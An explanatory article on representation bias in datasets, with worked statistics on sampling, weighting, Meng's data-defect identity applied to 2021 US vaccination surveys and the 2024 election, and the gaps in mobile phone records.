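# Representation bias in datasets: how digital records differ from the populations and events they describe, and what that does to fairness

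## What representation bias is and how it is measured

A dataset has representation bias when it contains too few examples from some part of the population it stands for, so that a model or an estimate based on it is unreliable for that part. The population can be people, places, photographs or days of weather. Researchers use the term mostly in machine learning, where a program (a model) learns a rule from recorded examples for predicting something about new cases. If the examples include few older patients, the rule may work badly for them, and its makers may not notice as long as it works for most people.

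Statisticians worried about whether data represented a population long before the term "representation bias" came into use. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-planned sample could stand in for a full count of a population. Chasalow and Levy recount in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) that some statisticians considered the idea dangerous. The profession then spent decades working out how to draw such samples. Much of the data behind current models was not collected using those methods. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues point out in *Representation Bias in Data* (2021) that data scientists mostly work with "found data" and had little or no control over how it was collected.

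### Who drops out on the way into a dataset

The target population is the people, places or events that a dataset should describe. Some of them can be left out at each of several steps between the target population and the finished dataset. Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* explains most of these steps through a famous polling failure. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* tried to predict the presidential election, so its target population was that year's voters. It took names mainly from telephone directories and car registrations. The resulting list of ten million people was its sampling frame, the part of the target population that a collection method can reach. The list left out voters with neither a telephone nor a car, who were poorer than the people on it and less likely to support the Republican candidate, Alf Landon.

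The sample is the set of people in the frame whom the collector actually approaches. The *Digest* wrote to all ten million people in its frame, so it lost nobody at this step. A pollster who contacts a thousand people can lose most of a small group by chance. People then decide whether to answer. About 2.4 million ballots came back, and Landon's supporters were more likely to send theirs. The magazine predicted a Landon victory, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. Hospital files and other records that daily business produces pass through similar steps, although nobody plans them. For a test result to reach a hospital file, a person has to seek treatment and a doctor has to order the test.

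Cleaning comes last, and later users of the data can easily overlook it. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) uses US Census Bureau income data filtered to the 1,664,500 people over 16 who worked at least one hour a week and had an income of at least 100 dollars in the past year. The filter makes sense for a study of earnings, but the filtered data doesn't represent American adults as a whole because it includes no one who is out of work. Other exclusions are harder to defend. *Middletown*, Robert and Helen Lynd's 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, tabulated schoolchildren's views on white supremacy but left out Black children's answers. The public still received the book as a portrait of America, as Chasalow and Levy describe.

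Losses at successive steps multiply. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population, and its members are half as likely as everyone else to be in the frame and, once in it, half as likely to respond. The group ends up with about 6% of the records, although neither step looks drastic on its own.

### The definition and its formal version

Much of this literature builds on the definition in Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021). The bias arises when the data used to build a model contain too few cases from one part of the population, and the model then performs badly for some of the use population, meaning the people, places or events the finished system is used on. Under this definition, under-representation counts as representation bias only if it makes the model's predictions worse.

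They describe three ways the bias can arise. First, developers may pick a target population that differs from the population the model will be used on. Data that represent Boston well may not suit Indianapolis, and data from the Boston of thirty years ago may not suit Boston today. Second, even if developers pick the right population and sample it perfectly, they may have few records of a small group, such as pregnant people, who might make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40. Third, the sampling itself may be uneven. A model of an infectious disease should cover all adults, but the records may come only from patients whom doctors considered ill enough to screen. Their longer example of uneven sampling is ImageNet, a photograph collection with about 45% of its images from the United States. The remedy depends on the cause, because a better sampling method does not help when the target population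 is wrong.

The same authors had earlier put the idea into symbols, in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019). Let P be the true distribution, which gives the frequency of each kind of case in the world, and let P̂ be the distribution in the training data. A learning algorithm searches for the function f with the smallest average loss over cases from P̂:

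minimise E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P̂ [ J(f(x), y) ]

Here x is the information about a case, y is the outcome to predict, and J is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The expression does not include P, so a kind of case that makes up 1% of P̂ gets 1% of the weight in the average, however common it is in the world.

A divergence, D(P̂||P), measures how far the training distribution P̂ lies from the true distribution P. It is zero if the two are identical, and a positive value means selection bias in the traditional statistical sense. (The paper prints the condition as "≥ 0", but it must mean "> 0", since a divergence is never negative.) Representation bias is a separate condition in which P̂ supplies too few examples from some part of the space of possible cases, so it can remain even when the divergence is zero. If a group makes up 5% of the true distribution, a sample of 1,000 records that matches that distribution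 exactly has 50 members of the group and 950 other people, and a model trained on it will probably be less reliable for the group.

Chasalow and Levy observe that "representation bias" covers two problems. A sample's proportions may not match the population's, or a group may be too small to learn from even when they do. The two problems need different remedies, because matching the sample to the population corrects the first but leaves a small group with the same small share of the data as it has of the population.

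How few is too few? Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error for a group g as a sum of three terms:

error for g ≈ σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ

The first term shrinks as n_g, the number of records from the group itself, grows. The second shrinks as n, the number of records from all groups, grows, because groups often share patterns and a model can learn about one from another. The remainder, δ, does not shrink with more data. σ, τ and δ vary by group and by task. A few records from a group are enough when τ is large and σ is small, but a group with a large σ needs more data of its own.

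Shahbazi and colleagues use a picture of a cat to show how the effect of a gap in the data depends on the task. A model learns from randomly scattered example points to label points as inside or outside the cat's outline. When the examples around one ear were removed, the models' outlines ran straight past the ear. The models missed 54% of the cat's points in that patch, compared with less than 5% over the whole picture. Removing a patch far from the outline made little difference, because the surrounding points already determined the answer there. A gap therefore does harm when the model cannot infer the missing part from nearby examples. Record counts cannot show whether it can, so they can only identify groups on which the model should be tested.

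### A worked example

A group's representation ratio is its share of the dataset divided by its share of the target population. Suppose group A makes up 80% of the population and 95% of the dataset, while group B makes up 20% of the population and 5% of the dataset. The ratio for B is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, so B has a quarter of the records it would have if the dataset matched the population. The ratio for A is about 1.19.

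To put one number on the whole mismatch, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It multiplies each group's share of the dataset by the logarithm of its representation ratio and adds up the results:

D(P̂||P) = 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.20) ≈ 0.163 − 0.069 ≈ 0.094 nats

(A nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm.) The figure is useful for little more than ranking datasets against the same population. It does not identify the missing group, it has no agreed threshold, and it changes to about 0.140 if the two distributions swap places in the formula. A high value is also not always a fault. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a divergence of 0.1603 between the occupations in WinoBias, a set of test sentences, and those of the American workforce. This is higher than the figure in the example, but WinoBias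 deliberately gives each of its 40 occupations the same 2.5% share so that common jobs do not dominate a test for gender stereotypes.

Now let a model trained on the 95/5 dataset have an error rate of 5% for group A and 25% for group B. Developers usually hold back part of their data as a test set, and this test set has the same 95/5 split. The average error in the test is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%

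while in the population it is

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 25% = 9%.

Rolf and colleagues state the general rule that the error in a population is the average of the group errors, weighted by each group's share of the population. If the shares in a test set are wrong, the average is weighted incorrectly. Here the developers would report an error a third lower than the real one, even though they had followed ordinary good practice. Suresh and Guttag call it evaluation bias when test or benchmark data do not represent the population the model is used on.

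Weighting the records corrects the average error rate. If each record from B counts four times and each record from A about 0.84 times, the measured error rate is 9%. But this average doesn't show that members of B face five times the error rate of members of A. Showing that requires a disaggregated evaluation, which reports errors for each group separately, and enough test records from B. A test set of 200 has only ten records from B, so each one changes B's measured error rate by ten percentage points.

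### Proportional samples and coverage

People who ask for "representative data" can want incompatible things. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard draw on four papers from 1979 and 1980 in which the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller collected the meanings of "representative sample". Some writers use the phrase only to praise their data. Of the more definite meanings, two matter most for machine learning. In a proportional sample, or miniature, each group has the same share as in the target population. Coverage means that every relevant group has enough examples, whatever its share. (Survey researchers use "coverage error" differently, for a sampling frame that misses part of the target population.) Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found that, of 108 papers introducing datasets in a special track of NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, 61% appealed to coverage and 14% to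 the miniature.

A proportional sample suits questions about the whole population, such as average income, the share of voters who support a candidate, or a model's overall error rate. The sample average then estimates the population average without correction. Coverage suits models that have to work for each group, comparisons between groups, and systems that will later be used on a different population.

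Coverage can also improve as a dataset grows while the representation ratio stays the same. Shahbazi and colleagues consider a group covered if the dataset has more than k records of it, and they cite rules of thumb of about 30 records, or 20 to 50 for each minority subgroup. In the example above, a dataset of 1,000 records has 50 from group B, and one of 100,000 has 5,000, but the representation ratio is 0.25 in both. Collecting more data in the same proportions can therefore fix poor coverage while leaving every unweighted average as wrong as before. The rules of thumb come from the statistics of simple averages, though, and a model that has to find complicated patterns may need far more than 30 records. Shahbazi and colleagues leave the threshold to whoever knows the application.

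A stricter standard, the "representation rate", compares groups with each other and ignores their shares of the population. With two groups, 1,000 records and a threshold of 0.8, the smaller group needs at least 445 records. A proportional sample of a population split 80/20 has only 200 records from the smaller group, so it fails. A dataset can't both match the proportions of such a population and give its groups nearly equal numbers, so someone has to choose between the two.

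Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested how the choice between proportional and coverage samples affects predictions. They took 195,665 Californians from the census file and trained simple linear regressions, each on about 31,000 people, to predict the logarithm of income from age, education, hours of work and other features. For the proportional sample, they drew people from 54 combinations of age band, sex and race in proportion to each group's size. For one of their coverage samples, they favoured people with unusual profiles by making a person's chance of selection increase with their distance from the most similar people in the data.

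On other Californians, the model trained on the proportional sample had a mean squared error of 0.7915, while the model trained on the coverage sample had an error of 0.8321, about 5% worse. But the coverage model narrowed the gaps between White people, who made up 62.2% of the Californian data, and Native Americans, who made up 0.9%. The gap in the distribution of predicted incomes fell from 0.240 to 0.164, and the gap among people with the same actual income fell from 0.0017 to 0.0010. These figures show that predictions became more alike across the two groups, but not how much more accurate they became for Native Americans. The coverage model's clearest gain was in the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, where it had the lower error in 41 of the 50 places and performed 4% better on average.

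The trade-off between the two kinds of sample does not always occur. In the error model of Rolf and colleagues, if records are equally informative in every group, the mix with the lowest error for the population as a whole gives small groups more than their share, because one more record helps a group with few records more than a group with many. For the 80/20 population, B should supply a third of the records if the part of the error that depends on a group's own data halves whenever its records double. The Californian models probably already had too many records for this to matter. Training on all 156,532 available people, five times as many, lowered the error only from 0.7915 to 0.7912, so more data on anyone would have helped little. With a simple model and plenty of records, moving the sample towards unusual people mostly makes the model fit the majority less well.

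Neither kind of sample can be representative on every attribute at once. In a proportional sample of 31,000 Californians, about 280 are Native American, and splitting them by sex and the three age bands leaves fewer than 50 in each cell on average. Splitting them further by education and place of birth will leave many cells empty. Chasalow and Levy argue that no sample can match the population on every variable, and that somebody has to decide which characteristics count. They were answering Kiær, who had compared his samples to a small barrel with the same contents as a large one, whichever way one probes it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard acknowledge that coverage by distance helps a disadvantaged group only if the group's members look unusual in the recorded features.

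### Problems that more records do not solve

Suresh and Guttag open their paper with an example of two colleagues who each try to fix a model by adding data about women. A medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the data include too few women with heart attacks, so she adds more such cases and retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. Her colleague trains a model on human assessors' ratings to predict from a résumé how suitable a candidate is for a job as a laboratory technician. The model rates women as suitable much less often than men. He also adds many more women to the data, but the model's behavior does not change.

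The heart-attack data lacked women, whereas the hiring data used flawed ratings as a proxy for true qualification, so a model that learned to reproduce them could discriminate by gender. If assessors mark down a third of qualified women, increasing the sample from 500 to 50,000 people leaves that proportion unchanged and only makes the model reproduce their judgment more exactly. In this framework, a sampling function picks people from the population, and separate functions turn each person's real characteristics into recorded ones. Repairing a dataset by changing the sampling assumes that the recording is already acceptable.

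They call faults in the recording measurement bias. If one factory monitors its workers more strictly than another, its records will contain more mistakes per worker, even if the workers are equally careful. Label bias is measurement bias that affects the outcome a model learns to predict and systematically disadvantages one group, as in the hiring ratings. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats label bias and missing records as separate problems. In its experiments, removing a minority group from the training data barely changed one measure of fairness on most datasets. Survey researchers have long made a similar distinction. *The total survey error framework*, in Bit by Bit, separates errors that come from whom researchers talk to from errors in what they learn from the conversations.

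Historical bias arises when an accurate record of the world leads to a harmful result because the world is unjust, so it can exist in data with no sampling or measurement faults. Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the usual premium for two-thirds of the usual benefit, citing the 1870 census and other mortality figures. Activists replied that the death rates of people recently freed from slavery could change, and that equal treatment was a matter of right whatever the death rates were. A larger or better-balanced sample could not have settled the second point. Developers can sometimes counter historical bias by deliberately over- or under-sampling, as Suresh and Guttag note, but the data then no longer match the real population, and developers need a reason for the distribution they prefer.

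### Harms and fairness measures

Representation bias is a shortage in the data, whereas representational harm is what a system does when it stigmatizes or stereotypes people. Suresh and Guttag, drawing on earlier work, distinguish representational harm from allocative harm, which a system does when it withholds opportunities or resources, such as a job or a loan, from some people. Their 2019 paper mentions a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often after searches for African American names. The stereotype is a representational harm even if nobody loses a loan because of it. If a lender turns somebody down because of such an advertisement, that is an allocative harm. Representation bias can lead to either kind of harm.

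Allocative harm is the easier kind to count, and most numerical measures of fairness deal with it. They compare groups defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability on which discrimination is restricted. Three measures are enough for most experiments on representation bias. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, and equal selection rates are called demographic parity. The true positive rate is the share of group members meriting the favourable decision who receive it, such as applicants who would repay a loan and are approved. Equal true positive rates are called equal opportunity. Accuracy is the share of decisions about a group that are correct. For each measure, the gap is the difference between two groups' values.

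In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 loan applicants, 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B, and half of each group would repay. A model approves 380 of the 400 applicants in A who would repay and 20 of the 400 who would not. In B, it approves 60 of the 100 who would repay and 10 of the 100 who would not. Its error rates are therefore 5% for A and 25% for B, the same as in the earlier example.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
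|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| True positive rate | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Accuracy | 95% | 75% | 20 points |

The selection gap and the error gap can change independently. If the model approved 75 good and 25 bad applicants in group B, its error rate there would still be 25%, but the selection rate would be 50% and the selection gap would disappear. Even a model that makes no errors will show a selection gap if the groups differ in the outcome. For example, a perfect test for a disease that is more common in one group will select more people from that group, and there would be no reason to correct that difference.

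True positive rates and accuracy also depend on the recorded outcomes. Suppose the hiring model had copied the assessors' ratings exactly. Measured against those ratings, its true positive rate and accuracy would both be 100% for women and for men. Of the three measures, only the gap in selection rates would indicate a problem.

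## US vaccination surveys in 2021: why a very large sample can be wrong

Despite its millions of ballots, the *Literary Digest* missed the 1936 election result by nearly 20 points. In *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, Lusinchi (2012) attributes most of the error to people who received a ballot and never sent it back. The usual explanation is that the sampling frame over-represented people with telephones and cars, but Lusinchi argues that this is wrong because those people also favoured Roosevelt in a 1937 Gallup poll.

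In 2021, two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination were wrong on a similar scale. This time statisticians could follow the error as it grew, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of the doses given, a check that few surveys get. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys' estimates of how many adults had received at least one dose with the CDC's count.

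| Survey | How it reached people | Responses | Main weighting variables | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Advertisement in Facebook users' news feeds | 250,000 a week | Age and sex | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Emails and text messages to sampled households | 75,000 every two weeks | Age, sex, race and education | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | Online panel recruited by home address | 1,000 a week | Age, sex, race, education, income and region | 4.2 points |

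Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, ran the largest of the three surveys with Facebook. Each day Facebook showed the survey advertisement to a random sample of its adult users, and about 40,000 people took part, according to *Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey*. In the spring of 2021 the survey estimated the vaccination rate at 70% when the true rate was 53%, as Peter Coy reported in *Are Vaccine Polls Flawed?* (2021). The textbook margin of error for 250,000 random responses is about ±0.2 percentage points. The Axios-Ipsos poll, with 1,000 people, had a margin of about ±3 points, and its error was only a little larger than that.

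The CDC's counts contain errors too. Bradley and colleagues used figures that the agency had already revised for late reports, and then allowed for a further 5% error in either direction. Within that margin, the Delphi-Facebook error would still be between 14 and 20 points. There were reports that the CDC had counted too many first doses. If so, both large surveys were even further off.

### Meng's identity

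Bradley and colleagues used a formula to explain how so many responses could carry so little information. One of them, the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng, had published it in 2018. Its short derivation starts with two numbers for each adult in the population. Y is 1 if the person is vaccinated and 0 if not, and R is 1 if the survey recorded the person and 0 if not. If the survey recorded n of the N adults, the average of R is f = n/N, the fraction of the population recorded.

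The survey's estimate is the number of vaccinated respondents divided by the number of respondents. Dividing both by N gives

estimate = average(R·Y) / f

Subtracting the true rate, which is the average of Y, gives the error:

error = [average(R·Y) − f · average(Y)] / f

The expression in square brackets is an average of products minus a product of averages, which is the covariance of R and Y. A covariance equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1−f)), because R is always 0 or 1. Writing σ for the standard deviation of Y,

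error = ρ · √(f(1−f)) · σ / f = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

The identity is exact for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are true. Meng uses the term "data defect correlation" for ρ, the correlation between whether a person is in the data and that person's answer.

For Delphi-Facebook, n was about 250,000 and N about 255 million, so f is 0.00098 and √((1−f)/f) is about 31.9. With 53% of adults vaccinated, σ is √(0.53 × 0.47), or about 0.499. An error of 0.17 then requires

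ρ = 0.17 / (31.9 × 0.499) ≈ 0.0107

The correlation (ρ) of 0.01 between being vaccinated and responding is small mainly because such a small share of adults took the survey. If 70% of the 250,000 respondents were vaccinated, the survey reached about 1.3 of every 1,000 vaccinated adults and 0.6 of every 1,000 unvaccinated ones, so vaccinated adults were about twice as likely to be in the data. In a random sample from a population of this size (N), ρ would typically be about 1/√N, or 0.00006.

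Meng's effective sample size is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. A random sample of m people has a variance of about σ²/m, so

m ≈ σ² / error² = 0.249 / 0.0289 ≈ 9

Bradley and colleagues also get a figure below ten for April 2021. The same calculation gives about 13 for the Household Pulse, 140 for Axios-Ipsos, and six for the *Literary Digest* poll, which had 2.4 million ballots.

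A larger survey would not have reduced the error if vaccinated people remained twice as likely to answer. About 70% of respondents would be vaccinated whether the survey had 2,500 of them or 2.5 million. ρ would rise with f, so the error would stay the same while the published margin of error shrank. Meng named this the "Big Data Paradox". Even if ρ had stayed at 0.0107 as the survey grew, which there is no reason to expect, Delphi-Facebook would have needed about 56 million responses to bring its error down to one point.

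The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), accepted the findings but disputed the name and the paper's statement that a larger sample compounds small biases. He argued that the two surveys would have been just as biased if they had been smaller. Shiro Kuriwaki, one of the paper's two lead authors, agreed that "persist" was exactly the right word, and added that bias makes up a larger part of the total error as the random part disappears. Gelman seems to be right about the wording. The practical danger is that readers take a narrow margin of error as a sign of accuracy.

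### Why weighting left most of the error in place

All three surveys weighted their responses to census totals. In the simplest version, statisticians sort respondents into cells, such as women aged 25 to 44 without a degree, and look up each cell's population. Each respondent's weight is the cell's population divided by its number of respondents, so a cell with too few respondents still counts in proportion to its population. Developers can weight training data in much the same way.

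Weighting does nothing about who answered within the cell. Suppose half of those women are vaccinated, but 70% of the ones who respond are. After weighting, the cell has the right influence on the total and still contributes a rate of 70%. If the weights reproduce every cell's total, what remains is

error = sum over cells of (cell's share of population) × (respondents' rate − cell's true rate)

The Household Pulse survey weighted its responses by education and race as well as age and sex, but its estimate of the vaccination rate was still 14 percentage points too high. The vaccination rate among its respondents must therefore have been, on average, roughly 14 points higher than among people of the same age, sex, race and education.

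Delphi-Facebook did not weight on education, so education is an obvious possible cause of its error. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that people with no college education made up 21% of the survey's weighted American respondents and 39% of the census benchmark. That 18-point shortfall could produce a 17-point error by itself only if the vaccination rate were 94 points higher among people who had been to college than among those who had not. No such gap existed, so most of the error must have come from differences between people with the same level of education.

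Bradley and colleagues suggest that one such difference was the ability to use complicated online systems. Early in 2021, people often had to use one to book a vaccine, and those who could were probably also easier to reach with an online survey. Age, sex and education only loosely indicate who has this ability.

In a cleaner test, Yang and colleagues compared the Facebook survey in India with a much smaller telephone survey by the polling organisation CVoter. After weighting, 66% of the Facebook respondents were men and 74% had been to college, compared with 52% and 13% in the census. The survey's vaccination estimates were off by 37 points on average, which made about 25,000 responses a week no more accurate than a random sample of two people. CVoter's weighted sample matched the census almost exactly on sex, education and urban residence, but its estimates were still off by 14 points on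 average. A sample can therefore match the population on every variable checked and still give a badly wrong estimate of the one being studied.

Weighting can still help. A Census Bureau working paper, *Nonresponse and Coverage Bias in the Household Pulse Survey* (2024), matched the survey's respondents to administrative records. They were less representative than respondents to the bureau's main household survey, but weighting appeared to reduce the bias greatly. Weighting works best on a variable closely related to the answer. The *Digest* had asked people how they voted in 1932, and weighting its 1936 ballots by those replies would have predicted a majority of the electoral votes for Roosevelt, although the estimates would still have been biased.

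Many survey reports give an "effective sample size" calculated with a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish. It is smaller than the number of respondents because unequal weights make an estimate noisier. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that this figure does not account for selection bias that remains after weighting. Meng's identity also holds for weighted data, with Kish's figure replacing n. In that case, ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and their weight, which is zero for everyone outside the sample. A survey can therefore have an effective sample size of many thousands by Kish's formula and nine by Meng's.

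### Can trends survive when levels are wrong?

When Coy asked for a response, a Census Bureau spokeswoman said the bureau describes the Household Pulse as experimental data that might not meet all of its quality standards. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), of the Delphi team, defended their survey in *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an earlier draft of the paper. They conceded that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they had built it to detect sudden changes in symptoms in each county, which requires many responses but not an accurate estimate of how common the symptoms are. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew someone sick nearby correlated strongly with official case counts.

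Their best evidence on vaccination concerns the ranking of states. They used the Kendall correlation, which measures how often two lists put pairs of states in the same order and equals 1 when the lists agree on every pair. On March 27, 2021, the correlation between the survey's ranking and the CDC's was only 0.26, but most states then had rates between 20% and 40% and were hard to tell apart. In simulations, a random national sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well that day. By early May the correlation had reached 0.8, and by the summer a matching random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people, so an effective sample size of nine is the wrong figure for ranking states.

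The evidence on trends is weaker. Within most states, the Kendall correlation over time between the survey's estimates and the CDC's figures was above 0.8. But the share of people who have ever had a first dose can hardly fall, and any two series that rise every week have a Kendall correlation of exactly 1, even if one rises much faster than the other.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also built a small model with two groups of equal size. People in the second group are always half as likely to be vaccinated as people in the first and a quarter as likely to respond. When the true vaccination rate is 30%, the survey's estimate is 36%. When the true rate reaches 60%, the estimate is 72%. With 30,000 responses from 250 million adults, ρ nearly doubles between these two points, from 0.0014 to 0.0027, although nobody's likelihood of responding has changed. That supports their argument that ρ is a poor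 index of data quality when the thing being measured is changing. But the error also doubles, from 6 to 12 points, so the survey shows a rise of 36 points when the true rise is 30. A bias cancels out of a trend only if it adds the same number of points each time, and here it multiplies the true rate. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys did overstate the speed of the vaccination campaign.

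A survey's estimate of a trend may be useful even if it is too high. Suppose vaccination rises by three percentage points in a week and a biased survey with very little random noise shows a rise of four. To get within one point as reliably, a pollster would need random samples of about 5,000 people in each week. Yang and colleagues found the same tendency in real data, where the American survey's effective sample size was larger for changes over time, and for differences between women and men, than for the overall rate. Part of that gain is automatic, because an error of one third is fewer percentage points when the quantity is small.

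From late July 2021, the surveys also got the trend wrong. Bradley and colleagues showed in an update on Gelman's blog that first doses levelled off in both large surveys while the CDC's count kept climbing. The CDC line crossed the survey lines in late November, so the surveys briefly matched the CDC's level, but only because they had missed months of growth. However, the CDC may have overcounted first doses. If it recorded some later doses as first doses, part of the continuing rise in its count was false, and the surveys' flat trends were less wrong than they look.

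The Delphi team also objected that the identity assumes people's answers are true. Delphi-Facebook and the Household Pulse asked people directly whether they had had the vaccine. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and one of the possible replies was "Yes, I have received the vaccine". An unvaccinated person who felt awkward about saying so could answer that a relative had received it. If the direct question led some people to claim falsely that they were vaccinated, part of the 17 points is measurement error, and the ρ of 0.0107 overstates the selection. Reinhart and Tibshirani raised this only as a possibility, and they knew of no experiment that had tested both wordings on the same population.

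Both sides give users similar advice, which is to check the data against another source for each question they study. Before one group of researchers used the Delphi-Facebook data to study COVID-19 and in-person schooling, colleagues compared the survey's schooling figures with two datasets collected from school districts and found good agreement. Bradley and colleagues cite this as a model of how to use the survey. Most of the survey's other questions may have no such benchmark, and they warn that failing to find bias in those answers does not show that the answers are unbiased.

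### The identity applied to the 2024 election

Elections also provide a true figure to compare surveys with. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) uses the 2024 presidential result to test the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American adults. The survey's organisers draw people at random from census data, then choose a similar respondent for each from an online pool. Chooi left out the survey's weights because they depend on the election result and so were not available before the election.

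Among respondents whom records confirmed as voters, the average ρ for voting for Donald Trump was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in Meng's analysis of 2016. The negative sign means that Trump voters were less likely to be in the sample. Matching on demographic traits had not removed this underrepresentation, much as weighting had not removed the bias in the vaccination surveys.

| State | Respondents | Effective sample size for Trump's share |
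|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4,222 | 19 |
| California | 4,035 | 13 |
| Vermont | 85 | 12 |
| Wyoming | 88 | 17 |

The survey recorded a roughly similar fraction of voters in every state, so the identity predicts a similar error in each if ρ is also similar. The extra thousands of respondents in Texas and California narrowed the margins of error but did almost nothing to reduce the error itself. Trump's true share was within the conventional margin of error of the survey estimate in the smallest states, but more than ten standard errors from it in the largest. These effective sample sizes include respondents who did not vote, so they reflect turnout as well as selection. Leaving non-voters out hardly changes the typical error in Trump's share, which was 13 points for all respondents and 12 for confirmed voters.

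Chooi then tried to use the identity as a correction. ρ can be calculated only once the true result is known, so Chooi borrowed the average ρ from the 2016 election, estimated f from that year's turnout, and subtracted the implied error from each state's 2024 figure. This reduced the typical error from 13 points to 5, compared with 9 using the survey's own post-election weights. It helped that Trump was a candidate in both elections and that his voters avoided the survey to a similar degree. Chooi cautions that the average ρ may change in future elections, especially if the survey changes how it selects people.

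## Mobile phone records: people without a phone and aid that depends on one

The vaccination surveys went wrong largely because of who chose to answer. Phone records avoid that problem because a network logs a call whether or not the caller would answer a survey. Researchers and governments use the records to track travel, model epidemics and find poor households. But the records cover only people who use phones, and only the activity a particular operator or app can detect.

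### What the records contain and whom they leave out

A call detail record is the entry that a mobile operator stores for each call. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) used records from Togo that contained the two phone numbers, the date, time and length of the call, and the mast that carried it. The operators kept similar entries for text messages and also logged mobile-money payments. The entries don't include the caller's income, age or sex. Researchers infer where people live and travel from the masts that carry their calls and texts, so they have little location data for someone who rarely uses a phone.

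An app location trace is a series of timed positions that an app records from a smartphone with its owner's permission. The American company SafeGraph collected traces from about 47 million devices through navigation, weather, social media and other apps. It gave researchers hourly visit counts for more than 6 million shops, schools, parks and other places. SafeGraph did not disclose which apps supplied the data, so researchers could not tell whose visits were missing.

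People without a phone are outside the sampling frame of mobile phone records. The International Telecommunication Union's *Facts and Figures 2026* estimates that 84% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, with ownership above 95% in high-income countries and at 57% in low-income ones. Two billion people are offline, and only 32% of people in low-income countries use the internet. *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026*, from the mobile operators' association GSMA, reports that women in low- and middle-income countries are 7% less likely than men to own a phone. The gap is 15% in South Asia and 10% in sub-Saharan Africa, and 383 million women have no phone. The overall gap is 13% for smartphones, which app traces require.

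Phone owners can also be missing from mobile phone records or misrepresented in them. *Comparing and integrating human mobility data sources for measles transmission modeling* (Kostandova, Prosperi and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may be missing from Zambian call records because they use WhatsApp instead or cannot afford many calls. A person with two SIM cards can be counted as two travellers, and a small child travelling with a parent is not counted. If a family shares a SIM, its record mixes several people's movements. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* notes that some owners switch off GPS to save the battery, or lose power altogether. Lack of signal is a smaller problem worldwide, since 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G network, but it can leave most of the travel in a remote district unrecorded.

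### Travel estimates in Kenya and elsewhere

Phone owners in Kenya were disproportionately wealthy, urban and male, as Wesolowski, Eagle and colleagues showed in *Heterogeneous Mobile Phone Ownership and Usage Patterns in Kenya* (2012). In *The impact of biases in mobile phone ownership on estimates of human mobility* (2013), the same team measured how much this distorted estimates of travel. They combined a year of daily movements by nearly 15 million phone users with a survey of socioeconomic status, phone ownership and phone use, linking the two through airtime spending, which both recorded. The travel estimates were "surprisingly robust" to large differences in ownership between regions and income groups.

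Neither source recorded the journeys of people without phones, though. The result therefore depends on non-owners travelling much like owners in similar circumstances, which these data could not test. *Bias estimates for MPD-derived mobility statistics in low-and middle-income countries* (Hosner, Strain-Fajth and Lefebvre, 2025) compares the two groups directly, using household surveys from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti and Ghana that covered both. Phone users moved significantly more than non-users on 13 of 15 measures of mobility and migration.

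They define the bias as the average among phone users minus the average among everyone. If a share p of people use phones, and U and N are the averages for users and non-users, then

bias = U − [p · U + (1 − p) · N] = (1 − p) × (U − N)

In Ghana, 50.9% of phone users had moved home within the country at some point in their lives, compared with 34.7% of non-users. Because of this 16.2-point difference, phone data would overstate the share of people who had moved by 2.6 points if 84% of people used phones and by 7 points if 57% did. In the Congo the difference was only 2.8 points, so the bias would be about one point even if 57% of people used phones. The bias is the difference between users and non-users multiplied by the share of people who don't use phones, so adding more phone users to the dataset would not reduce it, as with the vaccination surveys.

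Epidemic models can also work despite some bias of this kind. They often depend on which towns exchange the most travellers, and that ranking doesn't change if phone data overstate travel equally everywhere. *Time-aggregated mobile phone mobility data are sufficient for modelling influenza spread* makes this argument about Bangladesh, where phone owners probably travel more than other people. A constant overestimate would make outbreaks in different places look too closely synchronised, but probably wouldn't change the order in which the disease reaches them.

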